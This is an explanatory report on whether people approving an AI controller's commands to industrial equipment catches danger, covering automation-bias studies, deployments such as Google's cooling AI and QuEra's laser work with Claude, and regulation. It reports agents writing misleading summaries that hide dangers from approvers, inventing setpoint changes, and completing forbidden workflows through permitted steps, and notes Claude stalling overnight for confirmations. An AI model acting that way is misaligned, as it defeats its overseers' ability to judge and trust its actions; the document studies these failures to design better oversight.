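The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier objected to would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so the human check added very little. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if something broke. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

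The testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early on, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation. Poor information is another likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command to run a program can look routine without showing what the program will do.

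*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If approving a pump start takes one click but refusing it requires a written explanation, the screen's design encourages approval.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

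Suppose an AI controller proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. An attentive approver who catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones lets 2 through, while a tired approver who catches 30 per cent lets 7 through. At 30 seconds per request, reviewing all 10,000 takes about 83 hours, or roughly two full working weeks, so the tired approver is more realistic.

Now suppose a fixed rule sends only the 200 irreversible actions to the approver, and these include 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Reviewing them takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. An attentive approver lets through an average of 1.8 of the 9, and the one the rule missed also goes ahead, for an average total of 2.8 dangerous actions.

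| Actions sent for approval | Approver | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Attentive | 2 |
| All 10,000 | Tired | 7 |
| 200 irreversible ones | Attentive | 2.8 |
| 200 irreversible ones | Tired | 7.3 |

The last row shows that sending fewer requests doesn't help if the approver remains as careless as before. Selecting actions for review works better than having a tired approver see everything only if the approver catches more than a third of the dangerous actions. The rule also has to choose well. If the 200 actions included only 4 of the 10 dangerous ones, a total of 6.8 would still get through, even with an attentive approver.

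Fewer requests also mean fewer needless refusals. An approver who wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe actions would refuse about 500 of the 10,000, but only about 10 of the 200. After 500 needless refusals, a plant would probably tell its approver to be less cautious.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same general argument, that attention is limited and that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about a few things. Research on visual search also supports it. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. In the example, the rule raises the share of dangerous requests from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22.

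Yan's experiment shows that a shorter list of requests doesn't automatically make people more careful. In a third group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions by itself and asked participants about the other 10, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven, no better than those who answered all 18 requests. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to get tired, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a long shift.

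Programmers can also reduce requests with a sandbox, a closed area of a computer that keeps an agent's mistakes from spreading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut requests by 84 per cent. The nearest equivalent for a pump is a simulation like the one at Duke.

### An approver who sees only the agent's summary

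The example assumes that the approver can recognise every danger from what the screen shows. Suppose instead that the agent has misunderstood the equipment in 6 of the 10 dangerous cases, and its summaries of those cases leave out the danger. An approver who sees only the summaries can't catch those 6, however carefully they read. They catch 80 per cent of the other 4, so 6.8 dangerous actions go ahead, almost as many as with the tired approver.

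An agent may misread a log and write "outlet valve open, safe to fill" when the valve is shut. An operator who relies on that statement would then approve the action because of the agent's error. Agents at the air-handling plant invented setpoint changes, which could have misled an approver in the same way.

Showing the valve's signal directly on the operator's screen would let the operator see that the log was misread. But if the signal is wrong, as at Milford Haven, the screen would show a false reading that matches the mistake. To catch that, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as a flow measurement, a camera picture or a field operator who has looked at the valve.

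*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to have better evidence. In one case, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent fills a file with the full invoice data, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows what the agent put in the file can see the danger.

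Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four screens. The more detailed screens used software that recorded the agent's actions independently of the agent's own account.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
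| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking them to the overall effect may have helped further, but the estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also refused slightly more safe requests as the screens became more detailed. Because half the requests were unsafe, participants had more reason to be suspicious than an operator who meets one danger in a thousand.

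The facts on these screens were correct, which a real system can't guarantee. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations, so an approver would get no warning of the rest. Hossain and colleagues also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence.

People may follow a confident recommendation even when they have good evidence against it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the predictions were badly wrong, performance fell sharply, even though the screen also showed data that contradicted them.

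One remedy is to have the operator look at the evidence and decide before seeing the agent's proposal. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them less.

### When approval is more than a formality

Critics argue that such approvals are often a formality. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems in which a person confirms what the computer has already decided, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". This matters because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight. Manheim and Homewood accept that a person in the loop can provide effective control, but only if the developers design the system for it and can explain why it works.

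The testers who missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands support the critics, but they had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. Many of the reviewed experiments that found automation bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Three used experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of it. All four experiments that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The radiologists reading mammograms are an important exception, since they were experts and wrong suggestions still misled them badly.

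Warning people that an AI makes mistakes seems to be of limited help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted pictures of cells by colour, and the AI was wrong about one type of picture. Participants who had been warned misjudged 32 per cent of these pictures, compared with 35 per cent for those who had not been warned and 4 per cent for those who worked without the AI. In a second phase, the warned group misjudged 15 per cent and the unwarned group 24 per cent, so the warning may have helped more over time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to make sure that users understand what a system can and cannot do.

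On this evidence, approval is most likely to work when an operator who knows the machine receives few requests, can see evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and can refuse as easily as accept. It should also help if the operator regularly runs the machine by hand, to keep the knowledge needed to judge requests. None of these experiments tested experienced plant operators approving an agent's commands to their own equipment, so the share of dangerous commands they would catch is still unknown.

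A plant can measure how often an operator catches dangerous proposals by mixing test proposals into the operator's requests, with software that prevents them from running even if the operator approves. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. If an operator caught 24 of 30 dangerous test proposals, the estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent. Thirty tests are therefore enough to distinguish the attentive approver in the example from the tired one.

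## Equipment that AI runs without approval of each action

If an approver misses most dangerous commands and delays the safe ones, a plant may do better without one. Several companies have let AI controllers operate working equipment without a person approving each action, and some report good results over months. Each company relied on features of the equipment that kept mistakes from doing much harm or made them easy to catch.

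### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine learning had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. At that stage the system only made recommendations, and data centre managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

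By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. The idea came from operators' feedback, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). The operators had learned useful practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

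Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chooses the combination that should use the least energy within its safety constraints. It makes 288 decisions a day, so a person who spent 30 seconds approving each one would need 2 hours and 24 minutes a day.

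Before a command takes effect, the AI discards actions that it has little confidence in and checks the others against constraints that the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own constraints. If monitoring software later finds that the AI has violated a constraint, the system moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can end AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then take over.

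Google restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These figures compare the system with past performance, so changes in equipment or server load may explain part of the gain.

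Google has published little about the system's later record, and sources disagree about what type of system it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source rules out predictive control. But in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Both "reinforcement learning" and "predictive control" are defensible labels for a program that predicts the results of many possible settings and picks the best.

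### Chillers in two commercial facilities

Luo and colleagues describe how such a program works in much more detail. They tested theirs on a university's chiller plant and on a commercial building that contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it received 50 measurements and generated about 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings. It then discarded any combination that seemed likely to push a reading past its limit. For an upper limit u, a combination had to satisfy

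μ + α × σ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted highest value of the reading, σ measures how much several separately trained neural networks disagree about that value, and α sets how cautious the program is.

Suppose the chilled water has to stay at or below 8°C and α is 1. If the networks' predictions average 7.5°C with a spread of 0.3°C, the result is 7.8°C and the combination passes. If the spread is 0.7°C, the result is 8.2°C and the program rejects it. The program therefore leaves a larger margin in unfamiliar conditions, where the predictions tend to differ more. But all the networks learn from the same records, so a thermometer that has always read too low would skew all their predictions equally.

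Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee future readings will stay within limits. They tolerated small violations and adjusted the program by hand when necessary. The building's management system also checked each command and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

The program sometimes chose a setting because its effect was uncertain, to learn from the result. Such experiments are reasonable when they are likely only to waste some electricity or leave a shop warm, but they would be reckless with a pump that might run dry and be damaged.

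To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller, so that both faced similar weather, which made the comparison fairer than one with past performance. Energy use was about 9 per cent lower under the AI at one site and 13 per cent lower at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were two live experiments and not a lasting deployment.

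Other research on cooling suggests that checks outside the learned controller are useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports on a method that first trains a controller to imitate existing control and then corrects its unsafe actions before they reach the equipment. The method produced far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the score the controller learned from.

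### A distillation column in Japan

A chemical plant is a harder test because mistakes can spoil the product or create a hazard. In January and February 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tested a learned controller for 35 days at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. The controller ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points.

The column used waste heat, and its behaviour changed with the weather. The controller had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much of the waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa, conventional automatic control couldn't do this, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The AI took over those valves, while people continued to run the rest of the plant.

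Yokogawa developed the reinforcement-learning method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned on a simulator, and people reviewed its behaviour before it moved real valves.

The trial resumed after planned maintenance and continued for most of a year. In March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller. The companies reported that it worked in both summer and winter, avoided off-specification product, and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa later reported a second deployment of the method, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several controllers run the process that removes acid gases.

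This is a strong case for substitution, because the AI replaced skilled manual work on a real process. But the figures come from the supplier and its customer, and one good year is weak evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate λ, the chance of none in a period T is e^(−λT). That chance is 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so a period without failures makes any rate above 3/T unlikely.

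For the 35-day trial, T is 840 hours. Running that long without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 280 hours, or one every 12 days. A year without a failure rules out rates above about one every four months. IEC 61511 lets engineers assume that a controller has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To show from experience alone that this controller achieves that rate, the column would have to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Records from many columns would shorten that time, provided the columns really were similar.

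### A program that relocks a laser

QuEra's quantum computers hold individual atoms and control them with lasers, whose frequency has to stay constant to about one part in a trillion. Fast feedback loops "lock" the laser to the right frequency, but vibration, electrical noise or a blocked beam can break the lock and stop the machine. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) says an expert usually needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock, and that someone used to have to drive to the laboratory if it broke at night.

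The laser can settle at any of several frequencies, called modes. After a large disturbance, it may settle into the wrong one and still look locked. Restoring the control knobs to their old positions doesn't help. The operator has to sweep a coarse control far enough to move the laser out of the wrong mode, then ease off at the right moment. Only a check against an absolute wavelength reference can confirm that the laser is in the right mode.

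Four QuEra specialists had written a recovery script that copied what a person does at the bench. According to noze, it worked 58 per cent of the time and took about 150 seconds. *Holding the Light* says the script took two to three weeks to write, while Anthropic says it took several months.

QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated testbed with about $700,000 worth of equipment. Claude worked in a loop of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of the model. The first proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable, the second wrote it into the script, the third ran the script on the live laser and recorded every step, and the fourth read the record and decided what to change. The loop ran unattended overnight for hundreds of cycles.

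Claude's main improvement was to replace the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script first reads the instruments, then identifies the type of disturbance and moves only the controls that should help. If the frequency has barely changed, it adjusts only one or two. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96 per cent of development runs.

For the final test, QuEra disturbed the laser 700 times, 100 times for each of seven kinds of fault. The script received no information about what had happened. It restored the correct lock in 695 trials, or 99.3 per cent. Most recoveries took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds, and the hardest took about 10 to 14.

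Claude had finished its work before this test, and an ordinary script controlled the laser. An engineer can read the script, and it runs without a language model. The 99.3 per cent figure is therefore evidence that an AI agent can develop a very reliable controller when it can experiment on the real equipment. It is only weak evidence of how reliably Claude would relock the laser if it had to choose each step itself.

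If the lock breaks at night, and an expert needs an hour to arrive and 7.5 minutes to fix it, the average stoppage with the old script would be about 31 minutes (150 seconds plus 42 per cent of the expert's 4,050 seconds). With the new script, the average would be about 43 seconds, even if every attempt took 14 seconds.

QuEra attributes all five misses to one condition of the test rig and none to the script's logic, but a customer's rig may develop the same condition. It matters more to a customer that the script never reported a failure as a success, because an operator could rely on it to signal when it needed help. In all five cases the lock was back before the next trial.

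The laser also jumped to another mode on its own 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time. These faults are valuable evidence because nobody at QuEra chose them. Still, 43 recoveries out of 43 are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7 per cent.

### Twelve settings and a cautious agent

QuEra also asked Claude to improve the lock's quality, which depends on 12 feedback settings that affect one another. The agent remained part of this process, and by August 2026 QuEra had not yet turned the agent's method into a separate program.

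noze reports that Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 unattended hours and cut the residual error from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. QuEra describes roughly 12,500 evaluations of settings, none of which made the laser jump modes. Whenever a setting broke the lock, the system detected this and went back to an earlier one. With the new settings, the laser held its lock for about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, it would have lost the lock about 30 times.

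A tenfold improvement on the measure a program is optimising may exaggerate the real benefit. QuEra therefore had a specialist retune the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and compared the two results on a separate instrument. The results were indistinguishable over most of the range. But the specialist's tuning had left an important fault, a resonance near 220 kilohertz that his usual instruments didn't show, and Claude's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold.

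When the laser hardware itself failed during the pilot, Claude couldn't diagnose the problem because it understood the equipment only through its software. QuEra says that Evgeny Ostroumov, its laser specialist on the project, more than once stopped the agent from spending effort on results that looked right but weren't. In a press release, QuEra (2026) adds that engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof.

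Claude also often asked for confirmation before steps it considered even slightly risky, and if nobody was there, the experiment waited all night. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was too bold, which is sensible with expensive lasers. But the team could lose less time by deciding in the evening which of these steps the agent may take alone.

QuEra's results come from a testbed, and the company described live machines as the next step. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* covers the same work, which involves one subsystem of a quantum computer. OpenAI describes a related trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran measurements on an uncalibrated six-qubit chip. The model chose the settings and analysed the results, but a researcher had given it written instructions for each type of measurement.

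### Offshore platforms and mines

Industrial companies often advertise autonomy before they have it. Aker BP is building Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off Norway that will have three platforms, two of them normally unstaffed. The company plans to start production in 2027 and run the platforms from a control room in Stavanger. It eventually wants to be able to start the platforms with one button.

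For now, the AI systems planned for the platforms mainly give operators recommendations, such as prioritised lists of actions. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the project, writes in the trade magazine POWER that people should retain final authority and that full autonomy remains a long-term vision. He notes that one mistake in starting or stopping an offshore field can lose a week of production. Experimenting there can therefore waste far more time than on QuEra's laser, where a failed attempt wastes seconds.

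Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks for years at iron ore mines in Western Australia. These trucks rely heavily on mapped routes and fixed rules, so they are only a partial test of AI judgement. Mines can also keep people and ordinary vehicles out of the trucks' work areas or track them electronically.

### When automatic control caused damage

Even in a closed mine, an AI controller cannot directly observe every condition that affects its trucks. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia after heavy rain made the road slippery. A truck can measure its position precisely without being able to predict how well its tyres will grip the next stretch of road. A driver might have seen that the surface was wet and slowed down, although human drivers also skid.

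The best-documented failures of AI controllers involve cars. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while the computer was driving so that the two systems wouldn't conflict. Uber was therefore relying on one person to supervise the car, and that person had been watching a video on a phone. Uber stopped testing in Arizona after the crash.

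In a later accident, the fallback itself caused harm. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is often safer than blocking traffic, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

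There is little public evidence of comparable damage in factories and process plants, but this doesn't mean that such damage is rare. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions, whereas a factory usually has no duty to tell the public about a burnt-out pump. Suppliers also have good reason to publish successful trials and not mention controllers that customers switched off.

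Reports of successes can also leave out details. In Anthropic's account of the bubbles at Tetsuwan Scientific, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that, in Tetsuwan's own account, the system had to ask a person to carry the sample to the centrifuge and back.

### Conditions that made approval unnecessary

The main deployments can be compared on the points that decide how much harm a wrong command could do:

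| | Google's cooling | Distillation column | Laser relocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the relevant faults | Thousands of sensors | The plant's instruments | Cavity signal and wavelength reference |
| Usual cost of a bad action | Wasted energy or warmer servers | Spoiled product or wasted steam | Seconds or minutes of lost time |
| Fallback | Conventional on-site rules | Operators setting valves by hand | An expert relocking the laser |
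| Protection outside the AI | Local checks on every command | The plant's own safety systems | Limits and stops at the hardware interface |
| Reported tests with induced faults | None | None | 700 trials |

Reversibility probably mattered most. Google's AI could choose new settings five minutes after a poor choice, and QuEra's system could return to the previous settings. Reversibility also made learning possible, because a controller can try thousands of settings only if nearly all the bad ones do no lasting harm. Similarly, in the unaided runs on the Boston College microscope, the agent could usually repair a tip it had made worse.

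The fallbacks were strong because conventional rules and skilled operators had run the equipment before the AI did, so handing control back meant returning to a familiar method. That advantage may weaken at the column if operators get too little practice setting the valves.

Only QuEra reported tests with a large set of deliberately induced faults. Google and Yokogawa may have run similar tests privately, but their published results mainly cover normal operation. A controller can save energy for a year in which no valve sticks and no sensor drifts, so the savings alone don't show how it handles faults.

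None of these controllers had to judge whether a machine with normal readings was about to destroy itself, which was the hardest judgement in the restart example. Google's AI decided how to cool servers efficiently, and Yokogawa's decided how far to open valves. QuEra's script came closest, because a laser in the wrong mode looks locked, but the wavelength reference provided a reading that showed when the mode was wrong.

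By these standards, an AI controller could run the tank's pump without approval to hold any water level it chooses between 1.5 and 3.4 metres. It could do so because sensors measure the level, a poor choice is easy to correct, a simple control loop can take over, and a separate interlock prevents an overflow. Engineers could test this setup by closing valves and disconnecting sensors. Restarting the pump after an unexplained stop would still need approval, at least until the pump had a vibration sensor that engineers had tested on damaged bearings.

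## Who may approve an action and who answers for damage

When restarting a machine requires approval, the person with the authority to give it need not be the person who bears the consequences if the approval was wrong. Someone else may understand the machine better than either of them.

### Ability, permission, supervision and liability

People arguing about AI controllers often confuse four things. The ability to judge is the ability to tell whether an action would damage the machine. Permission to act means that the plant's rules allow someone or something to issue the command. A duty to supervise is an obligation to watch another's work and step in when necessary, and liability is an obligation to pay for a loss.

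A program that analyses vibration may judge the condition of a pump's bearing better than anyone on site but lack permission to start the pump. A newly qualified operator may have that permission but not recognise the sound of a bad bearing. The operator's supervisor must oversee the work, perhaps from another building. If the pump is ruined, the company that owns it pays for a new one, even if the directors have never seen the pump.

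An AI controller can gain ability through training, and an engineer can give it permission by changing a configuration file, but neither step gives it a duty or a liability. Under current law only people and organisations have those, and an AI system owns nothing it could use to pay for damage. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots, so that they could be responsible for damage, but no EU law has created one.

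Evidence that an AI controller judges danger to equipment better than operators do is a good reason to let it act, but it doesn't determine who should pay for the damage when the controller is wrong. Likewise, the need for a responsible person is not in itself a reason to have a person approve every action. The owner of a lift, for example, is responsible for its safety although nobody approves each trip.

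### How reactor and grid operators get their authority

US nuclear regulations tie permission to proven ability. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a company licensed to run a power reactor may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, meaning the devices that directly change the reactor's power or chain reaction. One of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone who uses other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs that operator's knowledge and consent.

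A reactor operator earns the licence through training and an examination by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) makes the licence non-transferable and limits it to one facility and the controls it names. The licence is therefore evidence only that its holder can run that particular plant. A comparable approval for an AI controller would cover one version of the software on one machine.

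Senior operators can also authorise a departure from the plant's licence in an emergency, if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would provide it. The NRC allows this because it can't predict every scenario a plant might encounter, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). This authority to break a rule would be much harder to write into software than the authority to follow one.

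The regulations don't require a person to approve every action. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval. The law treats such a system as part of the plant, whose design the company has to justify, and gives the operator's authority only to people. An AI controller in a nuclear plant would presumably also be treated as equipment.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standards require the companies that balance supply and demand on the electricity grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. A transmission operator can order a power station to change its output. The station must comply unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, so its staff can refuse an order that would break the generator.

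Software already adjusts many generators every few seconds, and relays automatically cut off customers if the grid's frequency falls too far, but people choose the settings for both beforehand. A plant could similarly let an AI agent adjust equipment within approved settings, while allowing a field operator to refuse any order that would damage a machine.

### Whether a reactor can run without a licensed person at the controls

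Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial nuclear reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026. It keeps licensed operators but ties them less closely to the control room. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the new rules are optional, so companies can still use the older ones.

Part 53 distinguishes plants where people must act to keep an accident within safety limits from "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", where the design does this without human action. At these facilities, according to Perkins Coie, another law firm, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones. eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* grants the licence to any individual whose job may involve manipulating the controls and who observes the restrictions. An AI system is very unlikely to qualify, since the licence is for an employee.

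In both classes, eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* still forbids anyone without a licence to manipulate the controls. However, it permits load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. According to the NRC's notice, the older rules in 50.54 don't allow this. Part 53 does, provided that at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant:

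- an automatic protection system with more cautious limits than the reactor's usual protection
- an automated control system
- a licensed person

The second option matters most for AI because it lets software both carry out demands and refuse them. A licensed person normally has to monitor the plant while anyone operates other equipment that could affect the reactor's power, but this requirement doesn't apply during load following. The company must still keep the staff listed in its approved plan, and only a licensed person can approve an emergency departure from the licence.

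Part 57, a proposal published in May 2026, would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* states that applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. But the Federal Register notice states that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls.

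Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in October 2026. That month, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change finalized under the 2025 executive order that also prompted Part 57.

These rules give plants more freedom when their design limits the harm, and do not require evidence that software judges better than an operator. The proposed test for the new microreactor class concerns the radiation dose after an accident. A reactor could pass this test even if a bad command could destroy its turbine, so the rules give little guidance on who should protect the equipment.

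### The December 2025 guidance on industrial AI

Most plants have no equivalent of a reactor operator's licence. In December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint advice on AI in operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is for owners of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks and power networks.

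CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency led with its Australian counterpart, advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Safety here covers damage to property as well as injury.

"Almost certainly" is strong but leaves room for exceptions. Just before it, the agencies say more mildly that AI "may not be reliable enough to independently make critical decisions in industrial environments". Their main reason is that AI can invent plausible but false information, as the agents at the air-handling plant did. The agencies give no failure rates, so the warning rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

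The agencies don't object to automatic safety decisions as such. They count some safety instrumented systems as a form of AI that doesn't learn, and these make safety decisions all the time. Unlike AI that learns, these systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can specify and test what they will do.

The advice on human oversight is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", which does not forbid such control, although a summary by NSA (2025), another of the agencies, simplifies the advice to including a human in critical decisions. According to the full document, a problem with an AI controller can also escalate before operators notice it, so the document suggests adding points for human intervention, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the equipment's state. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence,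 including their own senses, which would include hearing a bearing grind.

Owners should have fallback mechanisms that "revert to traditional automation or manual" control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the older system takes over. The agencies share Bainbridge's concern that operators may lose the skill to take over by hand.

CISA and its partners state that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they don't specify which humans. They advise owners to agree on roles with the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any integrator, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also want AI vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

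The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It might still matter in court, because an owner who let a language model make safety decisions in 2026 would find it hard to claim that there had been no warning against it.

### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union has binding rules, but most did not yet apply in October 2026:

| Law | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | In national law by 9 December 2026 |
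| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components in water or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by certain safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from an amendment that entered into force in July 2026. The duties for listed uses would otherwise have begun in August 2026.

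Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risk, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. An AI controller that runs a waterworks for months without approvals could comply if an operator can follow what it does and intervene in time.

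Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the developer and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that assigns an untrained person to approve actions would therefore breach its duty, regardless of what that person approves.

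Many industrial controllers will fall outside these articles. AI that controls a pump at a public waterworks may come under the water supply category if it is a safety component, but AI that controls the same pump in a private factory probably does not. The 2026 amendment also reportedly takes machinery out of the Act's direct application and lets the Commission add AI requirements through machinery law. If so, the August 2028 date matters less for machine builders than for makers of other products, such as lifts.

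The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to check safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before delivery, as most language models do. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. Anyone whose changes to a machine create a new hazard that requires new protection can take on the manufacturer's duties, so an owner who connects an agent to an old press could be treated in law as the press's manufacturer.

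The Product Liability Directive makes software, including AI, a product for which its maker can be liable without fault. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and it excludes property used solely for professional purposes. A field operator injured by a bursting pump could claim, and a court could order the maker to disclose evidence or, in some cases, presume that the product was defective. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it in 2025, so a company's claim for wrecked equipment depends on its contracts and on national law.

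### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves the blame when a learning machine causes harm. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew enough about what was happening and had control over it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns during use can predict what it will do later. In Matthias's view, society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

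One objection is that people choose to use unpredictable machines. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose can't foresee whom it will bite but is still to blame for the bite. An owner who lets an untested agent start pumps is in a similar position. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because it depends on how people design such systems and divide responsibility for them.

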